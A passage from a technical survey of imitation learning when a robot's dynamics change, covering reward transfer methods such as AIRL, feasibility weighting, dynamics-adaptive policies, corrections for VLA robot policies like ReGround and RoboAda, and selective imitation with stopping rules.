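2. If the learned reward is a function of the state and the action, its shaping term contains the next state that $P$ would produce.
3. Under $Q$ the same action leads elsewhere, so the shaping terms of successive steps no longer cancel.
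4. A policy trained on the shaped reward under $Q$ may therefore pursue something other than the demonstrator's goal.

In the gripper example, let the true reward be 1 for every step at the mug, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the mug in centimetres, and ignore discounting. Under $P$, a command of 10 brings the gripper to the mug and earns a shaping bonus of 10, after which no further bonus is available. Under $Q$, which triples the gain, a command of 3.3 reaches the mug but earns a bonus of 3.3, because the learned reward is still calculated as if the gripper moved 3.3 cm. A command of 10 earns the full 10 even though the gripper overshoots by 20 cm, and a command of −20 then earns another 20 while moving the gripper to 40 cm past the mug on the other side. Training on this reward under $Q$ would teach the robot to swing further and further past the mug. If the reward used the gripper's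 actual next position, the first overshoot would incur a penalty of 10 and the bonuses would cancel as before.

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to make the learned reward depend only on the state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal for the learned reward under $P$, then the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. It therefore leads to the right behaviour under any $Q$. The proof also requires that $P$ connect all the states through chains of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A robot that always alternated between two separate sets of states would violate this requirement, but letting it stand still would be enough to satisfy it.

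They also state the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to transfer to all dynamics. This is correct for rewards that depend on the state and action, because in a world where actions had no effect, such a reward could still favour one action over another, while the true reward would not. The claim seems too strong for rewards that use the actual next state, because their shaping terms cancel under any dynamics.

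### AIRL and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues' algorithm, AIRL, modifies GAIL, whose discriminator can't serve as a reward because it outputs 0.5 for everything once training has succeeded. AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form,

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s),$$

in which $g$ is the reward and $h$ absorbs the shaping. Training proceeds as follows:

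1. Run the current policy under $P$ and record what happens.
2. Train $g$ and $h$ so that $D$ distinguishes the demonstrations from these runs.
3. Update the policy with $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as its reward, and repeat from step 1.
4. Discard $h$ and train a new policy on $g$ under $Q$.

The first three steps need no knowledge of $Q$, but the last needs as much practice there as ordinary reinforcement learning.

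In the best-known test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. GAIL's original policy, which had been near-optimal on the healthy ant, scored −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so AIRL's reward led to about 41% of that score. In a small random environment with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when its learned reward depended only on the state. When the learned reward also depended on the action, the resulting policy did only slightly better than random behaviour after the dynamics changed.

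Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. In one such test, on a simulated running cheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the version that also used the action. A reward based only on states can't penalise violent commands, for instance, unless their effects show in the state.

Later results with AIRL were mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) also transferred a reward to a disabled ant, but reports being unable to match the performance Fu and colleagues had published for AIRL. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on one with all its legs doubled in length. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may partly explain the mixed results. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two common algorithms, PPO and SAC. Learning the reward with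 PPO and then training the new policy with SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, on both disabled and lengthened ants. Learning the reward with SAC transferred poorly. A theorem about the ideal solution doesn't guarantee that a particular training procedure will find it.

### Demonstrators in several environments

More varied demonstrations can remove the ambiguity without restricting the form of the reward. Assume, as Fu and colleagues do, that the demonstrator chooses better actions exponentially more often. Every reward that explains the behaviour under $P$ then has the form

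$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_P(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')],$$

where $\pi_P$ is the demonstrator's policy and $V(s)$ is how good it is to be in state $s$. The recordings reveal $\pi_P$ but not $V$, and any choice of $V$ fits them perfectly. With 100 states, that leaves 100 free numbers.

A second demonstrator who has the same goal but acts under $Q$ provides another expression for the same reward, with its own unknown $V'$. The two expressions must agree for every state and action, so 100 states and 5 actions give 500 equations for 200 unknowns. If $P$ and $Q$ differ enough for 199 of the equations to be independent, they determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour in a task that runs indefinitely.

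How much the second environment helps depends on where it differs from the first. Worn gripper pads change nothing until the gripper touches the mug, so recordings with worn pads reveal little about why people approach the mug from the left. Recordings with a non-slip mat under the rug, however, can show why people walk round it. The counting argument also requires that the demonstrators share a goal and choose actions in the assumed way, and that there is enough data to know their action probabilities precisely.

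Causal-invariance regularisation applies a looser version of this idea during training. It penalises a reward function that fits the demonstrations from some environments much better than those from others. A reward function that captures what people actually want should explain their behaviour in every environment, unlike one that captures only an accidental correlate.

### Following the path where the robot can

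Matching states avoids having to infer a transferable reward. The developer drops the actions from the recordings and trains a discriminator on pairs of successive states. The policy then practises under $Q$ and learns to produce the same transitions with whatever commands now achieve them. This handles the triple gain without giving the policy any information about it, but different friction or torque limits can make a demonstrated transition impossible. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Gangwani and Peng in which the policy matches an intermediate proxy distribution of states, while a second step brings the proxy closer to the demonstrator's distribution.

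Some demonstrations are better left out altogether. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, give the example of an arm with seven working joints that puts a book on a half-full shelf, sometimes reaching over the books already there and sometimes around them. An arm limited to three joints can follow only the first route, and may hit the books if it tries to approximate the second. Their method gives each demonstration a weight:

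1. Train a policy under $Q$ whose only aim is to stay as close as possible to the demonstrated states, starting from the same initial states.
2. For each demonstration $\xi$, add up the distances between the states reached and those demonstrated, with later steps counting for less. Call the total $d(\xi)$.
3. Give the demonstration the weight $w(\xi) = e^{-(d(\xi) - d_{\min})/\sigma}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest total and $\sigma$ sets how strict the filter is.
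4. Train the final policy by state matching, sampling demonstrations in proportion to their weights.

If $\sigma$ is 10 cm, a demonstration whose total is 20 cm above the smallest gets a weight of 0.14. The method needs practice under $Q$ and a state description that both robots share, but no equations for the new dynamics. In simulation, learning the weights took about 500,000 practice steps, and the final imitation took 70 million.

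The real-arm data contained 43 demonstrations that used seven joints and five that used three. Over 100 trials, the weighted method had a higher success rate than each alternative, and the smallest difference had a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. Its lead was less certain in simulation, where comparisons with an older feasibility filter gave p-values of 0.12 for a swimming robot and 0.19 for a running cheetah. A method that strictly follows demonstrated states did worse than GAIL because it also followed the impossible ones. Cao and colleagues had deliberately mixed the data so that imitating everything would fail. In the swimming task, for example, 1,000 of the 1,100 demonstrations came from bodies very different from the new one.

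A feasible path can also be a poor one. An arm with seven joints can follow every detour that an arm with three had to make, so the three-joint arm's demonstrations would all get high weights. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address this.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, object that a single policy can't follow demonstrators who move in conflicting ways, so its distance from their demonstrations is a poor measure of feasibility. They group similar demonstrations and train a separate GAIL policy for each group. If the discriminator classifies a demonstrated transition as the policy's own, the new body can probably produce it, and the transition gets a high weight. In simulation, they report better final policies than Cao and colleagues' method produced, but they note that there is nothing to learn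 if the new body can't reproduce any of the demonstrations.

### Recognising the dynamics in use

The methods above train a policy for one particular $Q$. Lu and Tompson (2020), in *ADAIL*, train one that adapts to a range of dynamics, using demonstrations from a single environment. The policy receives an extra input $c$, a code for the current dynamics. In each round of training, the algorithm does the following:

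1. Draw a setting $c$, such as a value for gravity and friction, and build a simulator with it.
2. Run the policy there with $c$ as an input.
3. Train a discriminator to distinguish these runs from the demonstrations, while removing information about $c$ from the features it uses.
4. Train another network to predict $c$ from a state, an action and the next state.
5. Update the policy to fool the discriminator.

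Without the removal in step 3, the discriminator could recognise the policy's runs by their unusual gravity, however well the policy behaved. When the policy is deployed, the network from step 4 supplies $c$. If a command of 10 has just moved the gripper 30 cm, the gain must be 3. The gain can be inferred only after the robot has moved once, so that first movement should be small.

ADAIL requires a simulator whose settings cover $Q$, and its main version also requires the true setting for each training run. It needs no practice after deployment. Lu and Tompson tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, with 16 demonstrations at a force setting of 1. Test settings ranged from −1 to 1, where a negative value reverses every push. GAIL trained across the same range without a code failed when the force was reversed, while ADAIL did as well with the reversed force as with the normal one. When ADAIL's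 policy was given random codes, it failed across the whole range, so it was relying on the codes.

On a simulated hopping robot, removing dynamics information from the discriminator raised GAIL's average score from 2,160 to 2,454. The spreads of about 612 and 431 overlap, so this is weak evidence that the removal helps. In a third test, Lu and Tompson excluded a block of gravity and friction settings from training on the running cheetah. The policy still did fairly well under those settings when it received their true values, but did worse with predicted values because the prediction network was less accurate there.

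### Preferring actions that still work as before

A robot with one damaged leg can still use the others normally. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, exploit this with an algorithm called DYNAIL, which adds a correction to the usual adversarial reward:

$$\eta\,\big[\log P(s' \mid s,a) - \log Q(s' \mid s,a)\big].$$

The correction penalises transitions that are likely now but were unlikely during the demonstrations, and $\eta$ sets the strength of this penalty. It steers the policy towards ways of completing the task in which actions have the same effects as they did then.

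DYNAIL estimates this difference without modelling either set of dynamics. It trains two classifiers to distinguish data in the demonstrations from data the policy collects while practising under $Q$. One takes $(s,a,s')$ as input and the other takes only $(s,a)$. Suppose the first gives a probability of 0.1 that the data came from the demonstrations, or odds of 1 to 9, and the second gives even odds. The state and action are then equally common in both sources, so the outcome must be nine times less likely under $P$, and the correction is $\log(1/9) \approx -2.2$. The algorithm alternates between practising, retraining the classifiers and the discriminator, and updating the policy with the corrected reward.

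The method needs practice under $Q$, but once the demonstrations are recorded, it no longer needs access to the environment they came from. It also assumes that every transition possible under $Q$ was possible under $P$. The gripper with triple gain violates this assumption, because every command except zero now has a different effect. The correction would penalise every useful movement without indicating which one to choose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in the deterministic simulators they use, and they limit the correction to between −5 and 5.

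DYNAIL learned from 40 demonstrations by a healthy ant and was then tested on ants with no, one or two crippled legs. Over 20 runs per method, all methods did well on the healthy ant, and DYNAIL's lead over behavioural cloning, AIRL and other alternatives grew with each crippled leg. In another task, a cheetah earned reward for running in either direction, but an obstacle blocked the way behind it. With ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, the cheetah tended to run backwards into the obstacle because running backwards is easier to learn. DYNAIL scored higher because its demonstrations showed the cheetah running forwards.

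Liu and colleagues also prove an error bound that depends on differences between $P$ and $Q$ only along the runs of the best policy for $Q$. It concerns how closely the learned policy would match the demonstrator if it ran under $P$, so it doesn't guarantee a good score under $Q$.

### Training across a range of dynamics

If developers can obtain experts for several versions of the environment, they can train one policy to cope with all of them. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, call this approach RIME:

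1. Choose a few settings, such as 50% and 150% of normal gravity, and record an expert in each.
2. Run one shared policy in all of these environments.
3. For every combination of environment and expert, train a discriminator to distinguish the policy's behaviour in that environment from that expert's.
4. In each state, update the policy to look more like the expert it currently resembles least, and repeat from step 2.

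RIME can be trained without knowing which $Q$ it will be tested on, provided that the chosen settings surround that $Q$. For the hopping robot, Chae and colleagues trained on the two extremes of gravity, with 50 demonstrations from each, and tested at 21 gravity values from 50% to 150%.

| Method | Average score | Score at the worst gravity |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 | 2,332 |
| GAIL on the pooled data | 1,798 | 959 |
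| Behaviour cloning | 1,130 | 649 |

Adding an expert at normal gravity raised RIME's average to 3,164 but left its worst score almost unchanged, at 2,316. Cloning's average fell to 799, probably because it merges the actions of experts who act differently in the same state. Training only at the four combinations of high and low gravity and mass also worked, with an average of 3,043 and a worst score of 2,431 over the whole range between them.

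A single policy without a code can succeed only if some action is good enough in every setting it may meet. The cart whose pushes may be reversed has no such action, so its policy has to find out which way the pushes go, as ADAIL does. Both methods suit a household robot better than those that practise after deployment, since a robot practising in a kitchen can break things. But both depend on the developers anticipating what might change.

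### Successors

These experiments date from 2017 to 2024, and most used small networks that took joint angles and speeds directly as inputs to control simulated bodies. Newer work is similar in scale. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) compares states in a learned space that is meant to reflect how the environment moves from one state to another. It tests mismatched dynamics on a simulated cheetah, using demonstrations from a cheetah with a torso half as long, and reports better results than several earlier methods. *Learning When to Stop* instead assumes full demonstrations under $P$ and recordings of an expert under $Q$ that show only the states. For a self-driving car, these recordings could be dashcam footage from a new city, which shows where good drivers went but not how they steered. The paper's guarantees also rely on letting the policy stop.

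## How current robot policies cope with changed dynamics

In 2026 several groups tested VLAs and other large policies on robots whose commands no longer had their usual effect. They typically ran a trained policy with frozen weights on LIBERO's household tasks, with a change that the camera images don't show.

### Changes that feedback absorbs

A policy that observes the scene again after every few actions can correct many errors without identifying their cause. In a pilot test reported in *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made LIBERO's objects 20 times heavier and cut friction to a tenth, and the policy succeeded as often as before. This was partly because LIBERO's movable objects are light. They weigh between 5 and 136 g, with a median of 23 g, so a typical object still weighed less than half a kilogram in the test. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied the masses by 100,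 bringing the median to 2.3 kg. The success rate of Cosmos Policy, which predicts future camera images along with its actions, then fell from 98.8% to 58.0%.

Some joint faults also reduce success surprisingly little. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint at a time in a simulated seven-joint arm controlled by π0.5, the successor to π0. Without a fault, the policy succeeded in 96.6% of runs. The success rate fell to 85% with one joint near the hand locked and 87% with another, but to 0% when the locked joint was the one that mainly raises and lowers the arm.

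Many tasks are physically impossible without that joint, but that doesn't explain all the failures. With the friction in one joint raised 300-fold, the arm can still reach every position, yet success averaged 55.1% across the seven joints. In another test, Jo and colleagues locked a joint for part of a run and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task once the arm was working normally again. This is compounding error caused by a mechanical fault, which had moved the arm into positions that the demonstrations don't cover.

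Feedback also takes time. In the earlier gripper example, a motor with half the usual gain covers only half the remaining distance at each step, so the gripper arrives late. When Zhang and colleagues limited one joint to 80% of its commanded torque, Cosmos Policy ran out of time after 520 steps on a task that took 217 steps with corrected commands. Some failures in these benchmarks may therefore be runs that would have succeeded with more time, which a user in no hurry might accept.

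### Changes that defeat feedback

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Right Goal, Wrong Body*, altered how a simulated arm responds to π0.5 on eight LIBERO tasks, where the policy normally succeeds in almost every run. They delayed the policy's commands, tripled the gain, rotated the robot's frame of reference for directions by 90 degrees, or combined several changes. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot touched the wrong object, displaced or dropped an object, or moved too fast. Each cell below gives the success rate followed by the rate of unsafe runs. The last two columns show results with a simple linear correction and with their method, ReGround.

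| Change | No correction | Linear correction | ReGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands 250 ms late | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.29 |
| Commands 400 ms late | 0.16 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.35 |
| Triple gain | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.77 |
| Directions rotated by 90° | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.29 |
| Combination | 0.00 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.23 | 0.97 / 0.17 |

Looking again doesn't correct for triple gain, as the gripper example showed, or for a large rotation. If the robot's directions are rotated by an angle $\theta$, and the policy always commands a move covering the full remaining distance to the mug, each step multiplies that distance by $2\sin(\theta/2)$. The factor is 0.52 at 30 degrees, so the gripper still reaches the mug, but 1.41 at 90 degrees, so it spirals away.

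Now suppose the gain and directions are normal but each command takes effect one step late. From 10 cm away, the policy sends a command of 10, then sends another 10 because the gripper has not yet moved. The gripper reaches the mug, moves 10 cm past it, comes back and repeats this indefinitely. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow. Real policies move in smaller increments and can tolerate longer delays, but 400 ms is eight control steps in this simulator.

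Real policies can also fail earlier than this simple model predicts. SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, succeeded in 1% of runs when Siddique and colleagues rotated its directions by 30 degrees. This is probably partly because these policies execute several actions between observations, so errors grow for longer before they can be corrected. Grasping also requires the hand to be at the right angle and in the right place.

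A constant offset causes a different kind of failure. If every movement ends 2 cm short, the gripper stops 2 cm from the mug. The policy then commands another 2 cm, but that movement also falls 2 cm short, so the gripper stays where it is. Zhang and colleagues added offsets of 0.03 or 0.05 radians (about 2 to 3 degrees) to every joint target of a simulated two-armed robot. The policy's average success rate on eight tasks fell from about 81% to 14%. A load in the gripper can have a similar effect because it pulls the arm down throughout the movement.

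It's unclear how much the changed dynamics contributed to the high unsafe rates in the table, because Siddique and colleagues report two different rates for the unaltered robot, 0.09 in one test and about 0.40 in another.

### ReGround: learning the new body from random movement

ReGround assumes that the policy still plans the right motion and that only its commands need changing. It works as follows:

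1. **Read the intended motion.** A model of the original robot predicts where the VLA's next 50 commands would have taken that robot. The path is $\hat x_1, \hat x_2, \dots$
2. **Learn the new body.** The altered robot makes smooth random movements inside a safe box, for about a minute. The method uses the recordings to fit a model of how this robot responds, and estimates any delay and a linear map from old commands to new ones.
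3. **Track the motion.** At each step, the method looks for commands $u_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j} \gamma^{j}\,\| W(\tilde x_j - \hat x_j) \|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \| u_j - \bar u_j \|^2 .$$

4. **Switch on only after a shift.** A monitor compares the robot's movements with the predictions for the original robot. Until it raises an alarm, the VLA's own commands go through unchanged.

In the formula, $\tilde x_j$ is the path the new model predicts, $W$ puts distances and angles on a common scale, and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The commands $\bar u_j$ are the VLA's commands after the method adjusts them for the delay and the linear map. A large $\lambda$ keeps the final commands close to $\bar u_j$.

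The monitor keeps a running total $S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - \mu - \kappa)$, where $e_t$ is the latest prediction error and $\mu + \kappa$ is slightly more than a normal error. The total keeps returning to zero on a normal robot, but a lasting shift in the dynamics makes it climb until it crosses a threshold. The monitor detected every altered run and raised a false alarm in 2.1% of normal runs.

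ReGround restored π0.5 to success rates between 0.90 and 0.98 under all five changes. The tracking step contributed little, since in validation the best $\lambda$ kept the commands at $\bar u_j$ and planning one step ahead worked as well as planning further. Most of the benefit therefore came from estimating the delay and remapping the commands.

A linear correction is enough when remapping the commands can undo the change in dynamics. Dividing commands by three undoes a tripled gain, and turning them back by 90 degrees undoes the rotation, so the linear correction succeeded about as often as ReGround in both cases. On SmolVLA with a 30-degree rotation, it did slightly better than ReGround (0.91 compared with 0.89). But remapping can't make a late command arrive earlier, and under both delays the linear correction lowered success and made every run unsafe. A linear correction that also estimated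 the delay might match ReGround, but Siddique and colleagues didn't test one.

With triple gain, ReGround succeeded in 96% of runs, but 77% of runs were unsafe. Most of its successes must therefore have included a collision, a displaced object or excessive speed, which the success rate alone does not show.

### RoboAda: inferring the change during the task

RoboAda also leaves the policy's plan alone, but the altered robot doesn't have to practise before it starts work. After each chunk of actions, the method does the following:

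1. A model trained on the original robot takes the motion that has just occurred and returns the command that would have produced it there. If a command of 10 moved the gripper 5 cm, the answer is 5.
2. For each direction of movement, the method compares three explanations: the robot is unchanged, it scales and shifts every command, or its response depends on the situation, as when a load appears after the grasp. An explanation gains weight by predicting new movements well before the method has fitted it to them.
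3. The method then picks the command with the smallest expected squared error, averaged over the weighted explanations.

Suppose the policy wants to move 10 cm, and the evidence equally supports an unchanged robot and one with half the gain. The best command, $x$ cm, minimises the expected squared error, $0.5\,(x-10)^2 + 0.5\,(0.5x-10)^2$, which gives $x = 12$. Once the evidence clearly favours half the gain, the command rises to 20 cm. In the experiments, the estimated gain reached the true value within four to six chunks.

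This caution keeps the method from trying to correct random errors. Under noise that averages to zero, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 58.9% of runs without correction and 62.8% with RoboAda. When Zhang and colleagues always assumed that the robot scales and shifts commands, success fell to 50.9%.

The evaluation covered five policies under eleven physical changes, including low gain, a softer controller, latency, loads and weak joints. With the correction, average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%, and π0.5 improved from 35.0% to 71.2%. When objects were 100 times heavier, the average over the five policies rose from 59.0% to 72.4%. The gain was largest on tasks that involve lifting an object into a basket (49.2% to 83.8%), but on tasks that vary the layout, the correction lowered π0.5's success from 96% to 87%. When objects were 200 times heavier, less of the lost performance could be recovered,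 and Cosmos Policy rose only from 36.8% to 45.0%.

RoboAda also beat seven other adaptation methods. On Cosmos Policy it reached 69.6%, compared with 52.3% for the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented the alternatives themselves, and none was designed for policies that output chunks of actions, so the comparison may favour RoboAda.

Correcting a policy's commands can't restore a movement that the robot has lost. Jo and colleagues trained a separate network to adjust π0.5's commands when a joint locks, which raised average success from 48.4% to 55.2%, but success stayed at 0% when the locked joint was the one that raises the arm. They also tried a standard method that recomputes the movement for the remaining joints, and specified exactly which joint had failed. It scored 46.8%, slightly worse than no correction. Small errors at each step added up because the method aimed only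 for the next position and didn't account for how far the run had already drifted.

### Completing the task without adapting

RoboAda's pilot did not show whether the policy had handled the heavier objects differently or moved as before. Xu (2026) investigated this in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* by examining the networks' internal activity and the movements they produced.

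Xu trained linear classifiers on the internal activity of seven VLAs. Using the activity for the words that name two objects, the classifiers identified the heavier object 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate at identifying the noisier object (81%) and the more expensive one (80%). Friction, fragility and size were also harder to classify than most non-physical properties. The evidence for friction is weaker because a language model supplied the labels and nobody checked them against human judgements.

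In a second experiment, six VLAs handled LIBERO containers with and without the weight of their contents. A carton of milk, for example, went from 31.7 g to 308.9 g, and the instruction changed to "full carton of milk". For open mugs and bowls, Xu left the instruction alone and added visible coffee or soup. He compared the first ten commands after the grasp, using the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{average difference between original and changed runs}}{\text{average difference between runs of the same kind}} .$$

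A value near 1 means the change affected the lift no more than repeating the task did. Most values lay between 0.97 and 1.07. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction mentioned a full carton, but also when it mentioned an "empty" one. Two other models lifted visibly full containers faster, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly.

The extra weight itself had little effect. Success was at most 8 points lower when a container was called "full" and made heavier than when it was called "empty". Visible contents had a larger effect on some policies, and π0.5's success rate fell from 90% to 77%. But Xu did not test visible coffee without the extra weight, so the unfamiliar image may have caused part of that drop.

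In LIBERO, a policy can lift a full mug the same way as an empty one and still succeed, because the simulated coffee can't spill. So a high success rate in LIBERO doesn't show that the policy could adjust its lift for a full mug in a real kitchen, where it would need to.

*MANIPHYSICSBENCH* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where the same action can't be right for every object, since a grip that suits a walnut would crush an egg. Ordinary simulators treat both as perfectly rigid, so after each run Park and colleagues calculate how much force the object could withstand at the recorded position and direction of the grip. If the recorded force is higher, they count the object as damaged.

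In tests with a simulated WidowX arm and six delicate objects, such as eggs, strawberries and paper cups, ten public policies completed 48.3% of the tasks, but only 13.5% without predicted damage. One policy moved the egg successfully in 91.7% of runs but damaged it every time. On LIBERO's arm, twelve policies completed 12.3% of the tasks, and 1.9% without damage.

The gripper commands were mostly close to fully open or fully closed, regardless of the object. Developers often reduce the gripper's position to "open" or "closed" in the training data, which removes any information about how gently the demonstrator held an object. Park and colleagues retrained one policy with labels for how far to close the gripper on each delicate object. The share of tasks completed without damage rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but overall success fell from 70.8% to 38.9%.

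The retrained policy still closed the gripper almost fully on a slippery ice cube and moved the cube roughly as often as before, so it hadn't simply learned to grip everything weakly. But it continued to crush paper cups, probably because the new labels called them "cups" without distinguishing paper from harder materials. The original and retrained policies also differed in their training data and method, so the new labels may not explain the whole change.

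### Evidence from real robots

Most of these results depend on simulated physics. LIBERO gives every object the same density, about a tenth of water's, so an object's weight depends only on its size. Park and colleagues haven't checked their damage predictions on a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, and their model of worn joints leaves out looseness in the gears. The reported recoveries therefore show that the corrections work for the changes researchers simulated, which may be easier to describe mathematically than those in a used robot.

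*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests π0 and π0.5 on two physical Piper arms with different histories of use. The method compares each commanded movement with the one measured by the robot's joint sensors and trains the policy to make up the difference. If the policy commands 10 cm and the arm moves 7 cm, the training target becomes 13 cm. Later differences are measured from the corrected commands, so repeated updates could overshoot. To prevent this, a penalty keeps the small set of trainable weights near their starting values.

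The method raised average success by more than 30 percentage points on each arm, for both policies, and also helped with objects that weren't in the demonstrations. This suggests that mismatches between commands and movements reduce success on ordinary used robots as well as on deliberately altered simulated ones. But two arms are a small sample, and comparing arms with different histories doesn't isolate any one cause, such as friction or loose gears.

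Latency has had more testing on hardware, mainly with moving objects. A rolling mug, unlike a stationary one, will have moved by the time the policy has computed its next actions and the robot acts. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested this on four physical tasks, including balancing a ball and kicking a football. For three of them, the researchers added 100 ms to the policy's 67 ms of computing time. They then trained the policies on the robot itself for at most ten minutes. Their method, which allows for the delay, succeeded more often than earlier ones.

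In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead made the policy faster and changed how the robot uses its output. Their VLA needs about 0.23 seconds, or six control steps, to compute a chunk of actions. By then the first six actions are out of date, so the robot skips them and starts with the seventh. It also begins computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one. In simulation, DynamicVLA completed 47.1% of tasks with moving objects, compared with 39.7% when it kept the outdated actions and at most 13.6% for the other policies tested. It also did better than the alternatives on 16 physical tasks, with 60 runs per task.

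Sudden disturbances remained difficult. When Xie and colleagues added unexpected pushes, collisions or sensor noise to the simulation, DynamicVLA succeeded in 26.5% of runs and the best alternatives in 20%. With 200 runs per policy, that difference could easily be due to chance. They didn't repeat this test on the physical arms, because they couldn't reproduce the same push reliably for every policy.

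## When the policy should stop or ask

Corrections such as ReGround and RoboAda work for changes that resemble those their designers anticipated, but no training method covers every change. Suppose a self-driving car is trained only on demonstrations from dry roads, and then it rains. Two policies can act identically on every dry road but differently on wet ones, so even unlimited dry-road recordings would not show which policy matches the demonstrator. A learner that must choose an action in every state has to guess what to do in the rain.

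Developers can avoid the guess by assuming something about the change, for example that gravity stays within a certain range. They can also let the policy stop.

### Selective imitation

Goel, Pei and Wang work out the second option in *Learning When to Stop*. Their learner has $m$ full demonstrations under the training dynamics $P$ and $n$ state-only recordings of the same demonstrator under the new dynamics $Q$. The learner produces a policy $\pi$ and a stopping rule, which ends the run just before step $\tau$ on the basis of what has happened so far. If the policy never stops, $\tau$ is $T+1$. For a small $\epsilon$, the pair should satisfy two conditions:

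$$\Pr_{P,\pi}(\tau \le T) \le \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{Q,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t<\tau} c_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q,\pi_D}\Big[\sum_{t<\tau} c_t\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

The left one is *completeness*, which means that the policy rarely stops under training conditions. The right one is *soundness*, which means that until it stops, the policy performs almost as well in the new environment as the demonstrator would under the same stopping rule. A policy needs both, because it could be sound but useless by stopping at once, or complete but possibly dangerous by never stopping.

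Neither condition limits how often the policy stops in the new environment. A car that pulled over on every rainy trip could satisfy both. Goel and colleagues show that the policy rarely stops there if the demonstrator visits mostly the same states in both environments. If the states don't overlap at all, their bound allows a stop in every run.

Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows when policies are deterministic:

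1. Keep every candidate policy that agrees with all the demonstrated actions.
2. Pick any one of these to run.
3. Use the state-only recordings to choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. At each step in use, compare the running policy's action with the validators' actions, and stop before acting if any of them differs.

Using all the surviving candidates as validators would be too cautious. A large class contains policies that match the demonstrations but differ almost everywhere else, including on dry roads missing from the data, so the car would hardly ever move.

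### Three candidate drivers on a wet road

Suppose three candidate policies remain, and they drive identically on dry roads. On wet roads, *Same-speed* changes nothing, *Early-brake* brakes sooner at junctions, and *Slow-bend* takes bends more slowly. The car runs *Same-speed*. Every trip in the new city includes a wet bend and a wet junction, and half the trips reach the bend first.

| True demonstrator | Validator | Bend comes first | Junction comes first |
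|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-bend | Slow-bend | Stops at the bend | Stops at the bend |
| Slow-bend | Early-brake | Takes the bend too fast | Stops at the junction, needlessly |
| Early-brake | Early-brake | Stops at the junction | Stops at the junction |
| Early-brake | Slow-bend | Stops at the bend, needlessly | Brakes too late at the junction |

A stop is late if the car has already departed from what the demonstrator would have done. If a coin toss picks one validator, it picks the wrong one half the time, and the wrong one is late on half the trips, so 25% of stops are late whichever of the two cautious drivers is the true demonstrator. Two independent tosses reduce this to 12.5%, and using both validators reduces it to zero. If the true demonstrator is Same-speed, all stops are unnecessary but none are late.

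SeqRejectron uses the recordings only for the states that come up and their order. If the recordings show drivers slowing down before wet bends, it doesn't use that as evidence for Slow-bend.

### Why about 1/ρ validators are enough

Let $\rho$ be the share of late stops that the developers will tolerate. Suppose we draw $K$ validators from the candidates, with replacement and with any weights, then draw one more policy in the same way to act as the demonstrator. On a given trip, each of these $K+1$ policies first departs from the running policy at some step. At most one policy can depart before all the others, and each is equally likely to do so because the draws are interchangeable. The chance that the demonstrator does is therefore at most $1/(K+1)$. Setting $K = 1/\rho$, rounded up, makes this chance less than $\rho$. For a tolerance of 10%, ten validators are enough, however long the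 trip and however many candidates there are.

The validators have to work for any candidate that might be the real demonstrator, because the real one isn't drawn at random. Goel and colleagues treat this as a game in which an opponent assigns a probability to each candidate and the learner chooses the validators. Whatever the probabilities, the learner can keep late stops below $\rho$ by drawing validators from the same distribution. The minimax theorem then guarantees that a single way of randomising the validators works for every candidate. The algorithm approximates it by playing the game many times, raising the probability of candidates that the current validators catch too late and drawing new validators from the updated distribution.

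### How much data this takes

Let $C$ be the highest possible total cost of a run and $\eta$ the tolerance for late stops. Leaving out a small computational error, the guarantee for deterministic policies is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{stopping rate} \le \frac{2Z}{m}, \qquad \text{extra cost} \le C\left(\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}} + \frac{3Z}{n}\right),$$

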